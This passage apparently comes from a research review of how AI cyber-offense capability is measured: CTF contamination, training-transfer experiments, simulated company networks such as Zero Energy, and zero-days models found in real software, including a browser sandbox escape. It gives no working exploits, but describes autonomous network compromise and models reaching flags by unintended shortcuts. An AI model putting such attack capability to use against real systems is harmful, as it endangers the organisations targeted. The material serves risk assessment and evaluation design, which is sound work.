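All these audits depend on a judge's view of what the designers intended. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that AI reviewers wrongly flagged legitimate CTF solutions as unintended, and that they became much more reliable when given the official solutions. The CTF-ABACUS judges didn't have the official solutions, so some of the 151 exposed flags may be legitimate solves. In an easy forensics challenge, finding a string in a file may be the whole task. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on trivial challenges.

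An unintended solution can also take more skill than the intended one. Wang and colleagues read ExploitGym traces and found that models often came across a more useful flaw near the one they had been given and switched to it. More rarely, a model decided the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability, although they count it as a failure in their main score. That stricter score is still the right one for a company deciding how urgently to patch a particular flaw.

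Trace audits, like rewritten challenges, catch remembered answers much better than remembered methods, because a model that follows a remembered method still demonstrates an exploit. The low count of recalled flags in CTF-ABACUS therefore doesn't mean that contamination had little effect on the scores. Fresh challenges are a better test of that effect, but even a solve that didn't rely on memory is evidence only about the kind of work it required.

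## Experiments that train or tune on some challenges and test on others

The most direct way to test transfer is to give a model extra training on some challenges, leave an identical copy as it was, and test both on other challenges. Apart from chance, any difference in their scores comes from the extra training. Fresh challenges and trace audits can't provide this comparison, because they use a model as its developer trained it. However, most of the models in these experiments are far too weak for expert-level challenges.

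### Training on example solutions

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 658 practice environments from a public archive of old contest challenges. Two open models solved 274 of them, sometimes with a public write-up as a hint. The researchers deleted the hints and trained open models from the Qwen3 family to imitate 486 of the successful runs.

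*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier produced 9,464 simulated solutions for training without any working environments. One copy of a language model acted as the hacker, and another simulated the computer by making up the output of every command. The second copy had a write-up and the flag, and could give a hint when the first got stuck.

Both experiments used the same three test sets. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

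| Test set | Level | Challenges | Untrained | CTF-Dojo | Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All three | | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

CTF-Dojo's overall gain is 9.9 percentage points, or 32 more challenges solved out of 323. Milner and colleagues quote a gain of up to 11.6 points, probably from another version of the CTF-Dojo paper. The percentage-point gain was largest on InterCode-CTF, but the odds of success rose by similar factors on InterCode-CTF (2.6) and NYU CTF Bench (2.4). The odds rose fourfold on Cybench, though that is only five more challenges solved.

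These gains are evidence of near transfer only, because the practice and test challenges cover the same six categories. Cryptography, for example, makes up 35% of CTF-Dojo's practice challenges and 26% of the test challenges. The two sets overlap less in their sources. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues dropped every write-up from the contests that the tests draw on. For CTF-Dojo, they describe removing three individual challenges that appeared in the tests, so other challenges from the same contests may have stayed in.

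### What the small models learned

CTF-Dojo nearly matched Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth of the examples. It's hard to teach much cryptography or reverse engineering in 486 solutions, so the model probably learned habits, such as inspecting files before guessing and retrying after an error, that helped it use knowledge it already had. It may also have picked up bad habits, because the only check on each example was whether it found the correct flag.

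Some of what the models learned was unrelated to security. Zhuo and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. On InterCode-CTF, the seven-billion-parameter bug-fixing model scored 0%, compared with 34.1% for a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. After training on the Cyber-Zero solutions, the bug-fixing model scored 46.2% and the general model 47.3%.

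Zhuo and colleagues go too far in concluding that software engineering skills don't transfer to security. When they read the runs, they found that the small bug-fixing model was failing to follow basic instructions, so much of its 46-point gain came from regaining the ability to work within the test's scaffold. The other models could have gained in the same way on a smaller scale, since the example solutions used the same format as the tests.

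Variety in training seems to help, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of the amount of training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.4% on InterCode-CTF before training on the Cyber-Zero challenges, 58.2% after training on a tenth of them, and 73.6% after training on all of them. But the full set also had about ten times as many solutions to train on. In a separate comparison, training on three solutions per challenge instead of one raised the same model's NYU CTF Bench score from 5.7% to 9.9%, without adding any new challenges.

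### Practice on a single type

Training on one type of challenge is a better test of far transfer, as long as the researchers report results on the other types. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the kinds that earn a reward. A program generated 5,000 cryptography challenges, and the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the easy ones.

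The share of new cryptography challenges that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 90%. The paper gives the starting share as 35% in one place and implies 10% in another, but the gain is large either way.

The researchers then tested the model on 120 picoCTF challenges of mixed types. In two of three training runs, the score rose to 18%, from either 7% or 10% (the paper again gives both figures). In the third run it reached only 8%. Muzsai and colleagues present this as generalisation beyond cryptography, but they don't report scores by type. They say that 95 of the 120 challenges came with files that their agent couldn't process efficiently. The other 25 make up 21% of the set, so a score of 18% may mean that the model solved most of what it could realistically attempt. Cryptography is likely to be overrepresented among challenges without files, so the whole gain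 could be near transfer.

A multiple-choice cryptography test is even less informative. One training run raised the score from about 4% to 19%, again counting a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Each question had four to eight options, so random guessing would score at least 66%. A model that scores 4% must be failing to give its answers properly, and the improvement probably comes more from fixing that than from learning cryptography.

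Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) report results by type in *unix-ctf*. Their program has 155 techniques for hiding flags using features of Unix-like operating systems, such as system logs, file metadata and unusual archive formats. The researchers kept 15 of these techniques out of reinforcement learning. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 11.6% of challenges based on those 15 techniques without extra training, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning. Another copy, trained to imitate 492 example solutions before reinforcement learning, solved 43.6%.

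The 27.6% is the safer figure because the second copy may have seen some of the 15 techniques in training. Bradway and colleagues describe excluding them from reinforcement learning but not from the 492 examples. Even the 27.6% shows only near transfer. For example, one excluded technique hides the flag in a particular kind of compressed file, but the library contains several other compression formats.

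The same models also attempted InterCode-CTF, where the types differ more:

| Type | Challenges | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Examples, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 33 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
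| All | 100 | 23 | 32 | 23 |

With reinforcement learning alone, five of the nine extra solves were in forensics, the type most like searching a computer for hidden flags. Cryptography gained one, and binary and web exploitation gained none, although six challenges are too few to show much. Transfer seems to weaken as challenges become less similar to the training task.

The evidence is weak, though, because each column comes from a single training run. The nine-point gain is also the net result of 17 challenges gained and eight lost, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

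The copy that did best on the excluded techniques gained nothing on InterCode-CTF overall, so a high score on new challenges from the same generator was a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. Similarly, *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) says that reinforcement-learning attack agents without a language model overfit to their training environments.

### Training a larger model

The largest model in these experiments is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as good at hacking as they could before its release. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train it on 264 challenges of many types, drawn from high-school and university contests and an unclassified set, and kept the professional-level challenges for testing.

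The professional-level score rose by less than the margin of error. On OpenAI's simulated networks, the model scored 0% without hints both before and after training. Neither imitating example solutions nor choosing among several possible next steps added more than four points.

This is surprising because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's odds of success more than doubled on every test set after training on 486 examples. Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most of gpt-oss's remaining failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent. If small models gain mainly by learning to work as agents, a model already trained to do so should gain less.

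That would also mean we can learn little from the large gains in small models about how further security practice affects a leading one. But 264 challenges is a small training set, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it did not fully cover the skills involved and contained no real zero-days. More or better practice might have had a larger effect.

### Tuning the scaffold

Developers can also tune the scaffold on some tasks and leave the model unchanged. AISI gained nearly ten points from two weeks of scaffold work on the model's instructions, its access to a command line and its handling of long tasks. The new scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that the unoptimised one needed.

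It's unclear whether the gain held on tasks that AISI hadn't used for tuning. AISI writes in its report that performance improved on the "development set", which normally means the tasks that engineers use while making changes. But according to the chart's caption, AISI ran the two weeks of experiments on a separate development set, which would make the chart a test on other tasks. If the caption is right, the gain carried over, but only to tasks from the same organisation. If the text is right, part of the ten-point gain could be benchmark-specific.

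Another scaffold was better tested outside its benchmarks. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models easier-to-use tools and a searchable store of hacking knowledge. The number of solved challenges rose from 39 to 73 out of 100 on InterCode-CTF and more than doubled on NYU CTF Bench. In the 2024 picoCTF contest, the system then ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams, while an older scaffold ranked in the top 47.2%. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the two benchmarks. But InterCode-CTF's challenges come from an earlier picoCTF contest, so this too is near transfer.

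### Leaving out one type at a time

An experiment that could settle the question of far transfer would leave each type of challenge out of training in turn. Researchers would write new challenges of, say, four types, and adjust their difficulty until the model solved 30% of each type before training. Matching the types by how hard people find them wouldn't be enough, because models and people find different things hard. They would then train four copies of the model, each on a different three of the types, with the same total amount of practice, and keep an untrained copy as a control.

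Suppose the results look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Type | Untrained copy | Copy that never practised this type | Average of the three copies that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | 30% | 40% | 54% |
| Cryptography | 30% | 36% | 58% |
| Reverse engineering | 30% | 42% | 52% |
| Forensics | 30% | 42% | 56% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 55% |

Practice raised each copy's scores by 25 points on the challenge types it had practised and by 10 points on the type it hadn't. On this measure, 40% of the gain carried over. The last two columns would be the same if skill transferred completely, and scores on the unpractised types would stay at 30% if it didn't transfer at all.

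The gains varied by challenge type. Cryptography scores rose only six points after practice on the other types, so cryptography seems to depend more than the rest on practice with its own challenges.

Some of the ten points might still come from learning to use the scaffold, as with the bug-fixing models. To check this, the researchers could train another copy on an equal amount of ordinary programming work in the same scaffold. If that copy scored 36% on the security challenges, six points of each gain would not come from security practice. That would leave four points on unpractised types and 19 on practised ones, so only about 21% of the security-specific gain would have carried over.

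An experiment like this needs many challenges. Reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 30% one takes about 350 challenges per group if each model attempts a different set, and the three public test sets together contain slightly fewer than that. Distinguishing 40% from 36% takes about 2,300 per group. Giving every model the same challenges would reduce these numbers, but someone would still have to write hundreds of matched challenges and keep them private.

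Outsiders can't run this experiment on the strongest models, because the companies that make them don't release the parameters. They can train a strong open model such as GLM-5.2 further, but it has very probably been trained on write-ups of every common challenge type already. To test it on a type it had never seen in training, they would have to filter its original training data and repeat much of the training. Even extra training is expensive at this scale, and Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars for the attackers they were imitating.

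Developers are in a much better position to test this. OpenAI's 264 practice challenges covered cryptography, reverse engineering, binary exploitation, forensics and web exploitation, but OpenAI held back a difficulty level rather than a type. Repeating the training with a different type left out each time would have given at least a rough measure of far transfer.

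## Simulated company networks

After OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 security challenges, the model still scored 0% on the company's simulated networks. Attacking a network takes many linked actions, and a model that can solve single puzzles may not be able to link them. Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, therefore test whether a model that scores well on CTFs can also complete a longer, less orderly task.

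In 2025, AI skill often didn't transfer from one type of challenge to another. That April, the security training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and matched people on one-step problems, but people did far better on the final multi-step challenges. The UK's AISI was already building its own cyber ranges by then. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that ordinary capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

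### What a range adds to a single challenge

Suppose a range simulates a museum's office network, and the goal is to read the list of donors. The attacker starts on the ticket-desk computer, which can reach the payroll system, the gift shop's stock system and a shared folder. The folder contains a password that works on neither system. The attacker spends two hours on the payroll system, which looks promising, but finds nothing useful. In the stock system, the attacker then finds the name of a technician who also looks after the donor database, and the password from the folder turns out to be the technician's.

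Every step in this attack is easier than breaking a modern cipher. The attack is hard because the attacker has to choose which system to try first, remember a password that seemed useless when it was found, and stop working on the payroll system before using up the whole token budget. A CTF tests these abilities much less, because it usually points the solver at one target with one weakness.

### Why recovery can matter more than skill

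If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. A model with a 97% chance of success at each step would therefore complete a 32-step attack only about 38% of the time (0.97³²).

With one retry per step, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. The chance of completing all 32 steps rises to 0.9991³², or about 97%.

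| Success rate at each step | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 38% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps and can retry each failed step once will finish almost twice as often as a model that succeeds at 97% and can't retry. For long attacks, the ability to recover from a mistake can therefore matter more than skill at any one step.

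Retries only help if the model detects that a step has failed. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, thezvi argues that developers can probably make a model reliable at any task it can do at all, provided that something can check the result. Networks often provide such a check, since a password either works or doesn't. But the table also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a model lacks the skill for a step, it may fail however often it tries.

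### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company whose network has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the steps fall into nine milestones, and the software shortens the record of earlier work during a run so that the model can continue for up to 100 million tokens.

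A second range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. On both ranges, the attacker starts with network access, and the designers have arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence. The ranges therefore test linking steps and recovering from errors more than choosing between routes.

AISI gives these results, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

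| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly a range score can change within a single model. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing three runs in ten would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, counting any retries, and finishing six in ten would require about 98.4%. A rise of about two percentage points per step would double the score, so a big jump on a range doesn't have to come from a new skill.

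Chance might also explain some of the gap. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more runs in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

The steps on The Last Ones probably aren't equally hard, though. At 96.3% per step, an average run would get through about 18 steps, but AISI reports that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, although a model with that average would finish about one run in five if the steps were equally hard. Ten runs per model is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that models get through many steps easily and then get stuck at a few hard ones, where more retries may not help much.

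Cooling Tower also shows that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of difficulty, because steps on different ranges are not equally hard. The newer Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range, The Last Ones, twice as often as the seven-step Cooling Tower. On the same assumptions, its success rate per step was 98.4% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower.

AISI points out that the first version got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower. It never had a proper chance to attempt the industrial part, so its failure on the range is weak evidence against far transfer from office computers to industrial equipment.

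GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both scored roughly 70% on AISI's expert-tier challenges, and each finished The Last Ones three times in ten. These results are about what one would expect if skill transfers, but two models are far too few to establish a relationship, and AISI designed both tests. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a further comparison.

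### Do open-weight models lag further on ranges?

In its July 2026 study, AISI matched two open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well. The comparison on ranges comes mainly from The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on single tasks | Closest match on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
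| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both models did worse on the range than their scores on single tasks would suggest, as would be expected if some of their gains were specific to CTFs. The token budget doesn't explain this shortfall, because the matches on single tasks stayed the same when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used the full suite.

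However, GLM-5.2's extra lag of three months amounts to only one Anthropic release. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If it had released Opus 4.6 a month after Opus 4.5, the same performance would have produced a difference of one month.

GLM-5.2 also doesn't seem generally bad at long attacks. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. It may have lacked one technique or had difficulty keeping a long plan going. AISI says it can't tell which from the progress curves, and it treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the single tasks because it has so few ranges.

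So open-weight models may lag further on ranges, but the evidence is thin. Cheap attempts could make up for part of the lag. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one succeeded. But the extra attempts wouldn't help if DeepSeek always got stuck at the same step.

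### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's benchmark CyScenarioBench tests linked attacks on more than one or two networks. In each of its ten long scenarios, a model has to plan an attack, adapt to what it finds and recover when something fails. Irregular reports an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

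Astra's odds of success on CyScenarioBench were about 3.9 times Sol's, compared with 1.7 times on ExploitGym and 5.8 times on SRE-Bench. The improvement from Sol to Astra was therefore not limited to single challenges.

It is less clear whether Astra became better at planning. If each scenario took ten independent steps, success rates of 27% and 59% would correspond to about 88% and 95% per step. Better technical skill alone could produce that increase, and so could better recovery from mistakes alone. To distinguish between these explanations, testers could start both models partway through an attack, after the same mistake, and compare how often each recovers.

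### Zero Energy

Once models could complete The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cybersecurity, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two main differences from The Last Ones: the network has stronger security controls, and the designers didn't plant a route through it.

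Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Three separate systems manage its accounts and permissions, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, so control of one doesn't automatically give control of the others. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a workstation for its most powerful accounts, and runs software that looks for malicious activity on its computers.

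The model starts on a machine connected to this network, without a username or password. It is told to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section, but gets no hints. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI kept internet access off.

Help Net Security gives the median times and costs from AISI's technical report, and Mathur gives the number of runs.

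| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

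Engadget also reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying the range "was solved the first time we used it". cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had revised its forecasts upwards throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them. Specialists who had tested these models for three years and knew the network in detail misjudged how hard it would be for the models, which is another reason to be careful with difficulty grades based on human judgement.

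The perfect records suggest that the Astra models are very good at recovering from failures. If a successful attack takes 20 steps, the 23 completed runs would contain 460 steps without a single unrecoverable failure. If each step had carried even a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of all 23 runs succeeding would have been about 1%.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76% on Zero Energy. The runs are less informative about other hardened networks, because they were all on this one.

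### Why memorised answers can't explain the result

When designers plant a vulnerability, they know how to exploit it, and that solution can leak. Zero Energy had no designed solution for a model to memorise. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up during the test.

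The Astra models probably did not find the password lying exposed somewhere, as models did with many of the flags in CTF-ABACUS. An exposed password would probably have helped Sol too, but Sol failed every time. AISI's report also describes the Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. They would not have needed to do this if the password had been in plain view.

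The result is weaker evidence that the models did not rely on remembered methods. Zero Energy runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and security researchers have published a lot about attacking it. Models have very probably read much of that work in training, and could have adapted known techniques to a new network without inventing anything fundamentally new. A human specialist would do the same, and the skill is still useful, but it is closer to near transfer than to far transfer. OpenAI may also have trained the models on its own simulated Windows networks.

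AISI says that it hadn't seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges and that the Astra models may be better at solving problems on their own. That is plausible, but part of the difference could come from the test, because a model that can follow a planted route has little need to design experiments. AISI could check this by comparing Sol's failed runs on Zero Energy with the Astra models' successful ones. If Sol also formed and tested hypotheses, but did it badly, then the range prompted the behaviour and the newer models were better at it.

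Unlike a puzzle, Zero Energy also had no guaranteed solution, because nobody had planted a route through it. The models may still have assumed it had one, since most tests do. AISI also told them exactly what to look for, whereas an attacker inside a real company would first have to work out which systems are worth attacking.

### The head start

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models more access than AISI intended. AISI had planned for them to break into the company's externally reachable machines first and work inwards, but they could reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine. They still had no passwords, but they started with network access that an attacker would normally have to break in to get.

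Zero Energy therefore can't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The rest of the attack still wasn't trivial. Sol presumably had the same head start and never succeeded, and AISI had not planted a route from the internal servers to the administrator's password.

Audits of CTFs can check whether a model used the intended flaw, but Zero Energy has no intended solution. A better test is whether the attack relied on a weakness that a real company might have or on one that existed only because of how AISI built the simulation. Real companies do misconfigure their routers, but this was a mistake in AISI's test setup, which AISI plans to correct. The next version will isolate the network better and test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

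### Conditions the simulation left out

Other differences from a real company could make an attack either harder or easier. The effects in this table are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Missing from Zero Energy | Likely effect in a real company |
|---|---|
| People or AI systems that respond to alerts | Harder, if they react in time |
| Credential Guard and related Windows protections | Harder, depending on the route |
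| Updates released since September 2026 | Harder, if the company installs them |
| Cloud accounts and cloud security tools | Different, and possibly harder or easier |
| Real users and old, forgotten systems | Often easier |

Credential Guard makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory. AISI turned it off because it worked poorly on a network of virtual machines. The goal was to obtain a login secret, so its absence could matter a good deal, depending on where the models found that secret.

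Old systems and careless users mostly help attackers. Zero Energy was small, new and tidy, while a company that has grown for 20 years may have forgotten machines on its network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The effect of leaving out cloud services is harder to judge. AISI acknowledges that few companies now keep all their systems on their own premises, so the simulation left out much of what a modern attacker would face.

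The biggest gap is probably the lack of a team that responds to alerts. In the calculation for linked steps, models could recover from errors and complete long attacks because failed attempts had no consequences. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of its attempts at each of 32 steps and can retry without limit. With no defenders, its chance of finishing is 100%. If defenders notice one failed attempt in five and remove the attacker from the network, that chance drops to about 49%. If they notice half of the failed attempts, it drops to 18%. Detection would hurt a model that relies on trial and error much more than one that usually succeeds on the first try.

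Astra was weakest at evasion on Irregular's Atomic Challenges, scoring 52%, so watchful defenders might cause it real trouble. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% with countermeasures including decoys and false leads. But the firm sells a product based on the methods it tested, and attackers who knew about the decoys might learn to avoid them.

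Having a security team also doesn't guarantee safety. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks on two real organisations by human testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The testers gained control of the central account system at both. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the testers still compromised that organisation later. A range is therefore unrealistic if it has no defenders or if its defenders always notice and stop an attack.

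### A floor, not a ceiling

AISI calls its results a conservative estimate of what the two models can do. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could all improve on them. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions.

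The word "floor" applies to the models' ability on this network from this starting point, not to attacks on companies in general. The models might have succeeded less often from outside the network or against active defenders, and AISI's statement is consistent with both possibilities.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also regards the result as a significant step up, but not as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. Diario TI adds that he expects such attacks to be detectable, which only helps if defenders react in time. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

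If the models can get through a simulated network that is better protected than many real ones, they can probably get through some of the weaker real ones too, at least once they are inside. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a claim about most real networks would need much more support.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the highest cyber risk level, called Critical, if it can either develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems using flaws that nobody else knows about, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability, but the models didn't carry out the whole attack because of the head start, and their goal was quite specific. According to Diario TI, OpenAI already places both Astra models at the Critical level.

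Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's finding that they trail the leading models by four to six months. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026, that lag would put the date between January and March. If open-weight models lag further on ranges, the seven months AISI measured on The Last Ones would move the date to April. Both estimates assume that the lag stays the same, and AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its study whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps.

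## Results on real software and in real attacks

Zero Energy was still a simulation. The evidence for field transfer (success on real systems) comes from phones, browsers and databases that people already use, and from records of what attackers do.

### Real systems with a fixed goal

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is a repeatable test on real products, including phones, routers, databases and common software libraries. The model gets a goal, such as using an app with no special permissions to copy a file from a phone's downloads folder. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. According to *FrontierCyber*, every model starts from the same position with the same tools and budget, and it succeeds only if it recovers a hidden flag that appears when it reaches the goal.

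GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's odds of success were about 3.5 times Sol's. That gain is larger than on ExploitGym and smaller than on SRE-Bench. Astra's improvement over Sol on benchmarks also appeared on real systems, as we'd expect if skill transfers.

Not all of those 86 solutions required a new discovery, because some challenges use older versions of software with known flaws, and the model only has to turn one of them into a working attack. But Astra also found several zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. One, in a widely used open-source database, let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it. Another let a phone app that only had permission to read text messages also change or delete them. A third was in a browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that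 keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

Some of FrontierCyber's goals may be impossible, so the highest possible score is unknown. Astra's 38% is therefore a minimum estimate of the share of achievable goals it can reach under these conditions.

OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench gives a similar result on a smaller scale. Its 22 challenges involve the kinds of software OpenAI uses to run code, read files and control network traffic. OpenAI says that all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one.

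### What the difficulty labels missed

Irregular predicts how hard each FrontierCyber challenge will be before any model attempts it. The prediction depends on features such as how readable the code is, how closely researchers have already examined it, how many steps an attack would probably take and which defences it would have to overcome.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
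|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% | |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but this may be chance. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals of 86 and 34 imply roughly 35 to 50 Easy challenges, 80 to 125 Medium and 45 to 105 Hard. With groups that size, a nine-point gap in either direction would appear about one time in four or five even if Medium and Hard challenges were equally difficult. Astra's lead on Easy challenges is too large to explain by chance.

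The first three labels predicted almost nothing about Sol's score. Sol may have failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the target, such as giving up early, which would lower its score about equally in every group. The difference between Easy challenges and the rest became visible once Astra had overcome such problems.

The labels may also treat some features as making a target harder when they make it easier for AI. Irregular treats heavy scrutiny by earlier researchers as a sign that a target is hard, which makes sense for people because the obvious flaws are gone. But scrutiny also produces published research that a model can learn from, as Macaulay and colleagues noted about browsers.

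Irregular expects some labels to be wrong and revises its difficulty estimates after the runs. It also advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single challenge.

The Elite result is weak evidence because there were only seven challenges. A model with a true success rate of up to about 35% could plausibly fail all seven. Still, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own tests.

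### From a test build to the released product

OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find new flaws and build a working attack. The company's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the test build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. The adaptation took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished attack could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

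Those 12 hours are a rare measurement of the extra time needed to move an attack from a test to a real product. The protections missing from the test added about 41% to the time the attack had taken so far. ExploitGym's main results also come from runs with standard defences off, so it would be useful to know whether such scores would collapse against real products or just take longer to achieve, as happened with this attack.

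This is one attack on one browser, and Astra could build on everything it had learned in the first 29 hours. Adapting an attack might take much more effort if a product's extra protection blocks the original approach completely. The average effort across only successful attacks would also be too low, because it would leave out every attack that a model never managed to adapt.

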